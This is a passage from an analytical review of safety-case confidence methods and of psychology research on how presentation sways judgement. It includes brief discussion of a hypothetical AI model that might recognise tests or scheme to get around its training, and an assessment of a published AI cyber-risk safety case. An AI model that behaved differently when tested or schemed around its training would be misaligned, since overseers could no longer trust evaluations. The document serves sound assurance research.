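| Worthless proof for hazard 20 | 0.765 |
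| Operating history shows hazard 21 occurring far too often | 0.777 |
| Worthless proof for hazard 20, and hazards 1–19 merged into one | 0.079 as published, 0.555 by the method's formula |

The second and third figures are so high because of the averaging. With 21 equal weights, no single hazard can move the total by more than about 0.05. The main claim is false if even one hazard is uncontrolled, but in an average, good evidence about 20 hazards compensates for bad evidence about the 21st.

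The last row tests whether the result depends on how the analyst divides up the hazards. Merging the first 19 hazards into one changes neither the system nor the evidence, but Graydon and Holloway report that support drops to 0.079 and uncertainty rises to 0.868, making an acceptable argument unacceptable. These figures appear to contain an arithmetic error. Three hazards remain after the merge, and their values of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815 average 0.555. Dividing the sum by 21, the original number of hazards, gives the published 0.079.

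With the correct average, uncertainty is only about 0.075, so the argument would still pass the method's informal test that uncertainty should not be very high relative to support. The criticism still holds in a weaker form, because a change in labels lowers support from 0.765 to 0.555. Equal weights also contribute to this fall, since merging the 19 well-supported hazards cuts their share of the total weight from 19/21 to a third. Support would stay at 0.765 if the merged hazard kept their combined weight, but Ayoub and colleagues don't explain how to choose weights.

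### An incomplete list of hazards

Another counterexample uses a Bayesian belief network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The argument is that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated hazards A and B, and the analyst is 90% confident that they have. Graydon and Holloway changed only the analyst's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When that confidence was 99.9%, the network gave 90.0% confidence that the system was safe. When it was 0.1%, meaning the analyst was almost certain that the list had gaps, the network still gave 86.4%.

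The cause is one probability table in the network. If the list is incomplete and the missing information was obtainable, the chance that the premises are adequate is 80%. In every other case it is 100%. The published results fit a 20% chance that the information was obtainable. An incomplete list then lowers the chance that the premises are adequate by about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, to 96%. Confidence in safety is then 90% × 96%, or 86%. (The printed inputs have 85% instead of 20%, which would make the result 75%.) Whatever the inputs, doubt about the list can't lower confidence in safety below 90% × 80%, or 72%. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it, but a reader who saw only the final percentage would not know that.

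### Other failures, and two tests on people

A method by Cyra and Górski has the opposite fault. It multiplies beliefs about the hazards together, so small doubts add up quickly. In one variant, the analyst is sure that 4 of 20 hazards are under control, has very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about the other 3. The method calculates very low confidence that the system is safe. It gives the same rating to a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards, so no cut-off could accept the first system and reject the second.

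Some methods failed because they measured the wrong things. Nair and colleagues' method rates the people who compiled the list of hazards partly by whether there is "information on the competency of the personnel", so two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence would score highly. Another method, from a European project called SERENE, assesses the frequency and severity of failures separately. It therefore gives identical results for a system whose worst failure is extremely rare and one whose worst failure is its most common, though the second carries at least 100,000 times the risk.

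Only two of the twelve methods came with a test on people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate simple arguments, and the method's answers typically differed from the students' by about one step on a verbal scale. The students' own repeated ratings varied by almost as much. But Cyra and Górski had used the same ratings to tune the method, and nobody knows whether the students were right. Nair and colleagues showed their method to 21 safety experts and recorded their opinions of it, which don't show whether it is accurate. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other 8 were neutral.

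The counterexamples are extreme, and a method that fails on them could still do well on ordinary cases. Graydon and Holloway accept this, but say that only studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments could show whether one does. They also worry that readers will trust a number more than an equally untested verbal judgement, and borrow the software researcher Bev Littlewood's phrase "superficially plausible nonsense". They didn't test whether readers do this.

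### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Vague words cause problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, where people interpreted an official estimate of a "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out engineers' serious doubts. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a method that they think keeps the benefits of numbers and avoids the counterexamples.

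They no longer recommend their earlier rules, the product and the sum of doubts, for general use. Under both, confidence falls at each level of the tree, so it ends up very low at the top for almost any argument. The old rules also treated every set of subclaims alike, whereas the new method chooses the formula based on how the subclaims relate. The table shows the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

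| How the subclaims relate | Formula | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, with each later confidence conditional on the earlier steps (here 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | Average, weighted by share | 0.865 |
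| One covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Each tackles the same concerns in an independent way | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

The answers range from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the formula. An author who wants a high number has an incentive to describe the subclaims as independent ways of tackling the same concerns. The method partly guards against this by requiring the author to defend the choice of formula in a side-claim and multiplying the result by the confidence in that side-claim.

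This feature also deals with the incomplete list of hazards. If completeness is a side-claim, 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 85% confidence in the list multiply to 76.5%. With Graydon and Holloway's 0.1% confidence in the list, the result would be 0.09%. Bloomfield and Rushby would have rejected the argument before calculating anything, however, because their method requires assessors to first resolve the defeaters and judge that the logic is sound. A worthless proof for hazard 20 would also halt the assessment, because nobody could accept that leaf as true.

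Weak leaves that pass the first stage are still a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas, like most, are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many. If assessors accept 20 hazard claims at 95% and another at 70%, the equally weighted average is 93.8%, barely below the 95% it would be if all 21 were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the numbers to draw attention to weak leaves, but a reader would have to check every leaf to notice them, not just the total.

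An average may also measure something other than the probability of the main claim. It can give the chance that the system copes with whichever hazard occurs, provided only one does. If the main claim is that all 21 hazards are under control, every leaf has to be true, and the probability of that is about 25% if the leaves are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby reject the merged-hazards example as contrived, since a good argument divides along natural lines. But an equally weighted average still depends on how the argument is divided. In their own figures, two leaves at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and replacing the first with ten leaves at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They reply that confidence in each smaller part would normally be lower. Weighting the parts by risk would also solve the problem, if assessors can agree on the weights.

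They report no test of the new method on people. Their evidence is derivations and worked examples, including one with probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". They present the method as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering.

### A trial on an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already applied the older rules to a published template for arguing that an AI model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In a fragment with only seven components, the overall claim could reach 95% confidence only if each component had about 99.3%. Multiplying the components' confidences gave the same answer as adding up their doubts. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be very hard to reach for lowest-level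 claims about the future, and expected a complete case to need even higher confidence. They thought arguments with several independent lines of support might do better.

One part of the fragment claims that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the model down within one more. Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives 21.8%, while the sum of doubts guarantees no confidence because the doubts add up to more than 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their new method and also got 21.8%. The steps build on one another, so multiplying was the right choice here, and a better formula could not make up for weak support for the individual steps.

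Barrett and colleagues also looked for a more reproducible way to get the numbers. They set up a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability, were given a summary of the panel's answers and revised their estimates, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the forecasters on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened.

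The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyberattack template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its training. Over ten runs, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as a strength. But Graydon and Holloway had pointed out that a method that always answers "medium" is perfectly repeatable. The defeaters, unlike the forecasting questions, had no known outcomes, so the trial can't show whether the panel was right about them. Today's models are also far more capable than the one on the panel.

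Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are very difficult to get, but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. But in structured interviews they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence visually where possible, instead of in text, for executives with little technical background.

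### True, false or uncertain

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose mostly dropping the numbers. They object that a number doesn't show how someone arrived at it, and that this information is lost as the number moves up the tree. Under their method, an assessor marks a leaf true or false only if the evidence clearly points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and methods are trustworthy. Otherwise the leaf is uncertain, unless the assessor can justify treating it as an assumption, for example because someone can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true.

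The main claim is then uncertain if the case needs an uncertain leaf. It is also uncertain if the warrant for the top step is uncertain or false, however good the leaves are. Because Model M might recognise tests, the leaf about its aims would probably be uncertain. If the case needs all three leaves, the main claim would then be uncertain too, and no amount of good evidence about monitoring could change that.

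The method labels both slight and grave doubts "uncertain", so a strict assessor might never accept a case for an advanced AI model. Hafver and colleagues reply that assessors should keep refining an argument until no uncertainty remains. They demonstrated the method on a small example, a machine-learning tool for finding cracks in images, but had not yet tested it on real cases.

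## Experiments on ease of reading and the look of rigour

Graydon and Holloway worry that readers put too much trust in numbers. Psychologists have tested similar suspicions for decades, asking whether clear print, repetition or the presence of an equation makes people more inclined to believe what they read. Participants mostly judged trivia, sayings and short scientific passages, so applying the results to safety cases takes some guesswork.

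Much of this research is about processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read, see or recall. If a tidy claim tree feels easy to follow, readers might mistake that ease for good evidence. The look of rigour is a separate worry, because boxes, symbols and percentages could impress people even when hard to read.

### The fluency heuristic is a different idea

In 2005 the psychologists Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig proposed the fluency heuristic, which people often confuse with the effect of ease on belief. When someone recognises two things and has to say which is larger, richer or more successful, the rule is to pick the one whose name they recognise faster. Someone judging which of two American cities is larger would choose the name they recognised first, and this often works because newspapers mention big cities more.

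Choosing whichever name is recognised faster is only a modestly accurate rule. Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, measured how fast students recognised the names of cities, companies and musicians. When two recognition times differed noticeably, the city recognised faster had the larger population 64% of the time, and the musician recognised faster had the higher record sales 55% of the time. In another of their studies, 80 students chose the name they recognised faster in 63% to 74% of the pairs where the rule applied.

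The students may have chosen the city whose name came to mind faster without using speed as a rule, since anyone who knows a city is big will choose it however fast the name comes to mind. *The limited use of the fluency heuristic* (Pohl, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2016) cites statistical models that separate the two explanations. They estimate that only 16% to 23% of choices were based on speed alone, and the share was also low when Pohl and colleagues reanalysed 21 data sets. Speed does have some effect. Hertwig and colleagues had 50 students count the syllables in some city names, which made those names easier to recall, and the students later chose those cities as the larger ones 55% of the time.

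The heuristic applies to choosing between two remembered names, but a reviewer of the Model M tree is judging whether a written claim is true. It might matter earlier, if a team compares two hazards and assumes the one they recall faster is the bigger danger. It doesn't predict whether a diagram will persuade anyone.

### How people could mistake ease for truth

Suppose someone reads that the ice cream cone dates from 1924 and has no idea whether this is right. If they saw the same claim last week, they will take it in more easily now. They may have forgotten seeing it and notice only that it feels familiar. They conclude that they have heard it before and that it is probably true. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, thought clear print could have the same effect, because a sentence that is easy to see may also feel familiar.

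It is often sensible to treat familiarity as a sign that a claim is true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, note that people mostly say what they believe, and that a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. A claim that keeps coming up is therefore more likely to be true than one that doesn't. It is a mistake to draw the same conclusion when a claim is easy to read for an irrelevant reason, such as the colour of the letters.

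People can also learn the opposite association, that statements which are harder to read are more likely to be true. In a 2007 experiment, the psychologist Christian Unkelbach gave participants easy questions with feedback, always showing true statements in faint colours and false ones in strong colours. Participants then judged faint statements true more often. In a further experiment, people trained this way even trusted new statements over repeated ones. But when Silva and colleagues varied colour and repetition together, participants trusted faint statements more, as they had been trained to, and still trusted repeated statements over new ones. So people can tell different kinds of ease apart, at least when they meet both at once.

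Ease may not fully explain why repetition makes statements seem true. Another account, referential theory, holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement, and that people judge the statement true because those links form a coherent whole. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) treats the two accounts as compatible.

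### Clear print has a small effect

Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that a city was in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones somewhat more often.

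Silva and colleagues report a difference of d = 0.13, where d is the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A d of 0.13 means that a randomly chosen clear statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen faint one roughly 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

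Later results vary widely. Silva and colleagues list one study in which legibility had no significant effect on its own, another with an effect size of d = 0.51, and Unkelbach's, with effect sizes between 1.09 and 1.65.

In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (2020), Vogel, Silva and colleagues directly compared legibility with repetition. Participants first rated how interesting 28 trivia statements were. They then saw reworded versions of these statements mixed with new ones, half in high contrast and half in low, and rated them from 1 to 6 for truth or for beauty. In the first experiment, each of the 264 participants gave only one kind of rating. In the second, 102 people gave both kinds, and learned which one to give only after each statement had disappeared.

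| Change | Truth, first experiment | Truth, second experiment | Beauty, first experiment | Beauty, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the content | +0.43 | +0.82 | No reliable effect | +0.16 |
| Raising the contrast | +0.10 | +0.24 | +1.00 | +1.28 |

Clear print made statements look much more attractive but only slightly more true. Vogel and colleagues think people rely on whichever kind of ease seems relevant to the question, and that earlier studies may have found larger effects of legibility because participants had no better cue to use. This is fairly reassuring about neat diagrams, because a reviewer has a lot besides the layout to judge by and may find a diagram attractive without believing it much more.

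### Repetition has a larger and more reliable effect

People tend to believe repeated statements more than new ones, whether the statements are true or false. This is called the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) on a scale almost identical to d. At that size, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time.

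Bowes and Fazio (2026) also found the effect in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before anyone collected the data. In the study, 296 American adults rated the truth of false statements from 1 to 6. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia and from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories. The effect is clear but small, and on average participants still leaned towards judging the repeated statements false.

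Research on the illusory truth effect has used a narrow range of material. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) found that Western universities had run all 181 studies they surveyed, and that most of the studies had repeated trivia word for word within a single session. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was only 0.17 for news headlines and 0.47 for claims such as opinions and marketing, though the second figure is based on 12 results.

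Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which the effect persisted among people who knew the relevant facts and among people who were paid to be accurate. In their own analysis, general warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether they came before the first reading or before the final judgement.

Asking people to judge the truth of each statement when they first saw it worked much better. This reduced the effect to 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.42 when people did an unrelated task. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found no effect when people focused on accuracy. But Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the protection wears off after about two days.

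When an experimenter had marked statements as false or doubtful at first reading, repetition on average made people believe them slightly less. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" and later feedback both reversed the usual increase in belief from repetition, while simple labels such as "disputed" had little effect. Each of these comparisons rests on few results, but they suggest that doubt is more effective inside a claim than in a general disclaimer.

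Safety cases are repetitive. The main claim may appear in the summary, in the top box, in the text that explains the diagram, and on the slides for the board. Prose reports do the same, so the problem isn't specific to claim trees. Reviewers whose job is to judge each claim should be less vulnerable to this repetition than managers who have read the conclusion five times without having to assess it. If a review takes weeks, a written initial judgement would at least give the reviewer something to consult besides a sense of familiarity.

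### Rhymes and photographs

A sentence's form can make it more convincing even when it is no easier to understand. In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) had 60 students rate the accuracy of 30 unfamiliar sayings on a scale from 1 to 9. Some sayings were in their original rhyming form, and some had one word changed, so that "Woes unite foes" became "Woes unite enemies". The rhymes averaged 6.38, and the two altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions equally easy to understand, and all 60 said no when asked whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately.

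A rise of more than a full point is large compared with the effect of repetition. But the materials made an effect easier to find, because vague sayings have no clear truth conditions and readers can't check them. Some of the rewording may also have changed the meaning slightly. "Great buyers are bad lenders" isn't quite the same claim as "Great spenders are bad lenders", even though the 20 people who checked the materials saw no difference. In a follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the rhymes' advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned people to separate a saying's form from its content. A warning about the exact feature that misleads people may therefore work better than a general reminder that some statements are false.

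Photographs can have a similar effect. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which Newman and colleagues showed people statements such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. People judged statements true more often when a photograph of the subject accompanied them, even though a photograph of macadamia nuts contains no information about their ancestry. Several later experiments found the same. One explanation is that the picture makes the subject easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

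Like these photographs, a circle marked "alignment tests" in a GSN diagram is on the same topic as the claim above it but contains no results. The comparison applies mainly to readers who never open the document the circle refers to.

### Irrelevant neuroscience, equations and charts

In experiments on the look of rigour, researchers add something scientific that has no bearing on the argument. In 2008, the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave explanations of psychological findings to 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course, and 48 experts. Some explanations were good and others merely restated the finding. Half of each kind contained a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the logic.

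Untrained readers, students and experts all preferred the good explanations. But the untrained readers and the students found explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, especially if the explanations were bad, and the students still did so after a semester of the course. The experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the neuroscience was included. The bad explanations were circular, so the neuroscience hid an error that a careful reader could have found without knowing any neuroscience.

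Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and a colleague showed in 2016 that irrelevant detail from a more basic science makes explanations more satisfying across several sciences, not only when the detail comes from neuroscience. For example, they added chemistry to an explanation of something biological. People seem to like references to smaller parts or more fundamental processes, whether or not these explain anything. For Model M, the equivalent might be a leaf with measurements of the model's internal activity, which could impress readers whether or not anyone has shown that the measurements reveal its aims.

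A 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments by Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a modest overall effect on how people rated a text. The effect was stronger when people could compare versions with and without the neuroscience, and it was stronger on how satisfied they felt than on how convincing they found the text. A safety reviewer normally sees only one version and has to decide whether it is convincing, so the effect on a real review may be weaker than the best-known experiment suggests.

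An irrelevant equation can make research seem better to some readers. In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two research abstracts. He had added a sentence to one of them with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense in context. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the equation higher, but Eriksson didn't find this among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. Readers without the mathematical training to see that an equation is irrelevant may assume that it is over their head.

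Eriksson's experiment is the closest experimental support for Graydon and Holloway's suspicion about numbers, but the two situations are not very similar. A calculated 93.8% confidence is relevant to a safety case even if the formula behind it is bad, so an engineer could recognise Eriksson's equation as nonsense and still accept an average that conceals a weak leaf.

The evidence for similar pictures is much weaker. In an experiment by McCabe and Castel, people thought the reasoning in neuroscience articles made more sense when a brain image accompanied them. Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this result but couldn't reproduce it, and they eventually ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the image had little or no influence, and this is the best-tested finding about decorative scientific images.

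Tal and Wansink reported that 97% of people believed a drug worked after seeing a simple chart beside the text, compared with 68% of those who read only the text. The chart added no information, and they concluded that it persuaded people by looking scientific. Dragicevic and Jansen suspected that it might instead have helped people understand the numbers. In four replications on two online platforms, published in 2018, they found that adding the chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to improve understanding, though probably only slightly.

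These failures matter for claim trees because a GSN diagram is also a technical-looking picture. If a brain scan or a bar chart barely makes readers more likely to believe a claim, there is little reason to expect boxes and arrows to do much more merely by looking technical.

### Does hard-to-read text make people think harder?

One possible defence of claim trees is that they are harder to read than prose, so readers would have to slow down and might then notice the weak leaf or the missing warrant. The best-known evidence for this came from a 2007 experiment in which 40 students solved more trick questions when the font was hard to read. Such questions typically have an obvious but wrong answer, so the result seemed to show that difficulty makes people distrust their first impression.

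The finding that hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning didn't replicate. Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 further experiments and found that the font had no effect on the number of correct answers, although participants took slightly longer over the hard-to-read questions. They also looked for conditions under which the font might help, such as a particular setting or level of ability, and found none.

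Experiments on fonts are a poor guide to the effects of diagrams, however, because grey italics add no information about the problem, while an arrow from a claim to its evidence might. If claim trees help reviewers find weaknesses, it will be because they show how the argument fits together rather than because they are hard to read.

### From trivia to claim trees

If people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, a claim tree should affect new and experienced readers differently. Someone who has never seen GSN has to learn what a parallelogram and a hollow arrow mean, so the diagram will feel harder than a page of prose and should make them less confident. An engineer who reads such diagrams every week finds them easy, and so might be slightly more confident.

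The look of rigour should instead sway outsiders more than experts. In Weisberg's and Eriksson's experiments, irrelevant science swayed outsiders but not experts, so an executive who can't follow a diagram might still be impressed by it. These experiments don't show whether the diagram's difficulty or its impressive appearance would influence such a reader more. They also tested additions that were irrelevant by design, while the boxes in a safety case usually refer to something real.

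Another limitation of most of the repetition experiments is that each person judged both repeated and new statements, which makes the contrast between them easy to notice. Only 5 of the 366 effect sizes in Ye and colleagues' analysis came from experiments in which each person saw just one kind. These averaged 0.17, with an uncertainty range that easily includes zero. A safety reviewer usually sees one case in one format, so has no such contrast to notice.

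On the six-point truth scales, repetition raised average ratings by between 0.15 points in Bowes and Fazio's trivia and 0.82 in Vogel and colleagues' second experiment, or 3% to 16% of the distance from "definitely false" to "definitely true". As a crude conversion, if confidence in Model M rose by the same share of its scale, it would rise by 3 to 16 percentage points. The bare diagram leaves open a 40-point range, so omitting the logic and the warrant could mislead a reader far more than an attractive layout could.

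Small shifts could still add up in a large case. If reviewers should be 92% confident in each of 20 independent leaves but the presentation raises this to 95%, the calculated confidence that all 20 are true rises from 19% to 36%. If a leaf needs 95% confidence to pass, all 20 would also pass when none should. Nobody has shown that a diagram shifts confidence in each leaf by even three points. Testing this would require splitting reviewers at random into two groups, showing one group the evidence as a tree and the other the same evidence as prose, and including cases in which the evidence is bad.

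## Experiments on splitting a question into parts

The person who draws a claim tree chooses which possibilities to list. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how such lists affect judgement. In some experiments, people largely forgot the possibilities that a list left out. In others, splitting a hard question into parts made people's answers much more accurate.

### Why a car won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system could fail. Students considered trips delayed by at least a minute because the car failed to start, and estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each branch of the tree (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

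The full tree had six main branches and a seventh labelled "All Other Problems". Two other groups of students saw a pruned tree with only three of the six, plus the same catch-all branch. The instructions told every group that the main categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5% of delays, the ignition for 14.4%, mischief for 5.1% and other problems for 7.8%, a total of 46.8%. A group whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put 14.0% there.

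| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The starting, ignition and mischief branches had accounted for 39 percentage points. When those branches were missing, the students moved only about 6 of the points to "other" and the rest to the branches that were still on the page. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

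The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems a little too strong. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing probability to "other", while the students moved about a sixth. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part.

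A second study found the same pattern. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree, which listed fewer faults, thought the car was less likely to have a starting failure of any kind.

These experiments compare one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records. If the full tree led students to overweight rare causes such as mischief, some of the error is in the estimates of the group that saw it. Either way, the two groups gave very different answers to the same question.

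### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give a low share to "other". The first, availability, is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page may not come to mind. The second is ambiguity about what each branch covers. Someone who thinks of a faulty starter motor but sees no branch for it might count it under "battery". The third, credibility, is that people may assume whoever drew the tree included everything important. To separate these explanations, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed people thinking up causes of a fault.

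The explanations matter for safety cases because they call for different remedies. Prompts to think of more hazards would help reviewers who forget some, and clearer definitions would help those who are confused about the categories. Neither would help much when a reviewer trusts the author's list, which is often reasonable if competent engineers wrote it. In the car experiments, though, the instructions warned people that the list was probably incomplete.

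### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. When people judge whether A is true rather than B, their answer is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

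Replacing a description with a list of its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, generally increases its support. People may remember possibilities they had overlooked, and the ones they had already considered may seem more important once someone has named them. Similarly, in the 1978 fault-tree experiments, a branch gained importance when the diagram showed it as two branches.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same for a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

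When the short list offered two diagnoses and "none of the above", doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. When the long list named three of the other possibilities, the same possibilities received 69% in total, and the average probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. In the theory's terms, support for the other possibilities equalled support for the two original diagnoses when they were grouped as a single item (50/50), and was 2.2 times as large when three of them were named (69/31), although the doctors had learned nothing new about the patient.

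In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The four average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%. Totals like this arise when people lump several alternatives together. When the only alternatives were surviving the hospital stay and dying during it, one group of students put survival at 78% on average and another put death at 21%, for a total of almost 100%.

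Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four other conditions, 32% did.

Support theory predicts that splitting can make people more or less confident that a system is safe, depending on which claim is split. If the company lists three reasons why Model M is harmless and leaves "M causes harm" as a single phrase, readers should become more confident that M is safe. If it lists the ways M could cause harm, such as planting bugs or corrupting data, they should become less confident. An ordinary claim tree mostly splits the claim that the system is safe, because its author is arguing for that claim.

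### Lists that lower a probability

Naming examples can also lower the judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that atypical examples lowered it, while typical ones made no difference. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though both descriptions cover the same deaths.

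Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, explain this drop as narrow interpretation. Someone who reads "a disease" thinks of common killers such as cancer. Someone who reads the list thinks mainly of the diseases on it, and these may replace the common killers instead of adding to them. Support theory, as Tversky and Koehler stated it, can't account for the drop. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, also report conditions in which people's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to less than 100%.

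The variety of the examples matters too. In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people overall gave higher probabilities when the listed examples were diverse than when they were similar. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The diverse version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead.

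So a partial list of hazards could be worse than no list. If an author writes "a meteor strike, a flood, sabotage by a rival or any other cause", readers may picture only the unlikely events named and judge the total risk lower than if the author had written "any cause".

### Several claims that must all be true

Support theory mainly concerns alternatives, where any one of the parts would make the description true. Many safety cases instead need all of their subclaims to be true, and people make a different mistake when they judge such combinations. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985), participants estimated the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event. As a group, they greatly overestimated the chance of all three.

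This is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes such estimates too low. But Fischhoff used unlikely events, and people might do better with claims that are each 95% likely.

### The same evidence in a different order

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who study how jurors reach verdicts, thought that people don't add up evidence item by item. As Klein (1993) outlines the general idea in *Decision Making in Action*, people in some situations build a plausible explanation from the information they have and choose the decision that matches it. For a juror, the explanation is a story about what happened.

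In an experiment published in 1988, Pennington and Hastie had mock jurors listen to a summary of a murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. The content was the same in every version, but each side's statements came either in the order of the events or grouped by witness, as they would be in court.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Jurors who voted guilty |
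|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The order of both sides' evidence also affected how strong each side seemed. Pennington and Hastie took this to support their view that people are most confident when only one good story is available.

The change in the conviction rate from 31% to 78% is much larger than the effects of clear print or repetition. But it appeared only when one side had story order and the other didn't. When both sides had the same order, the conviction rate barely depended on which order it was, so a format that treats both sides alike may do little harm.

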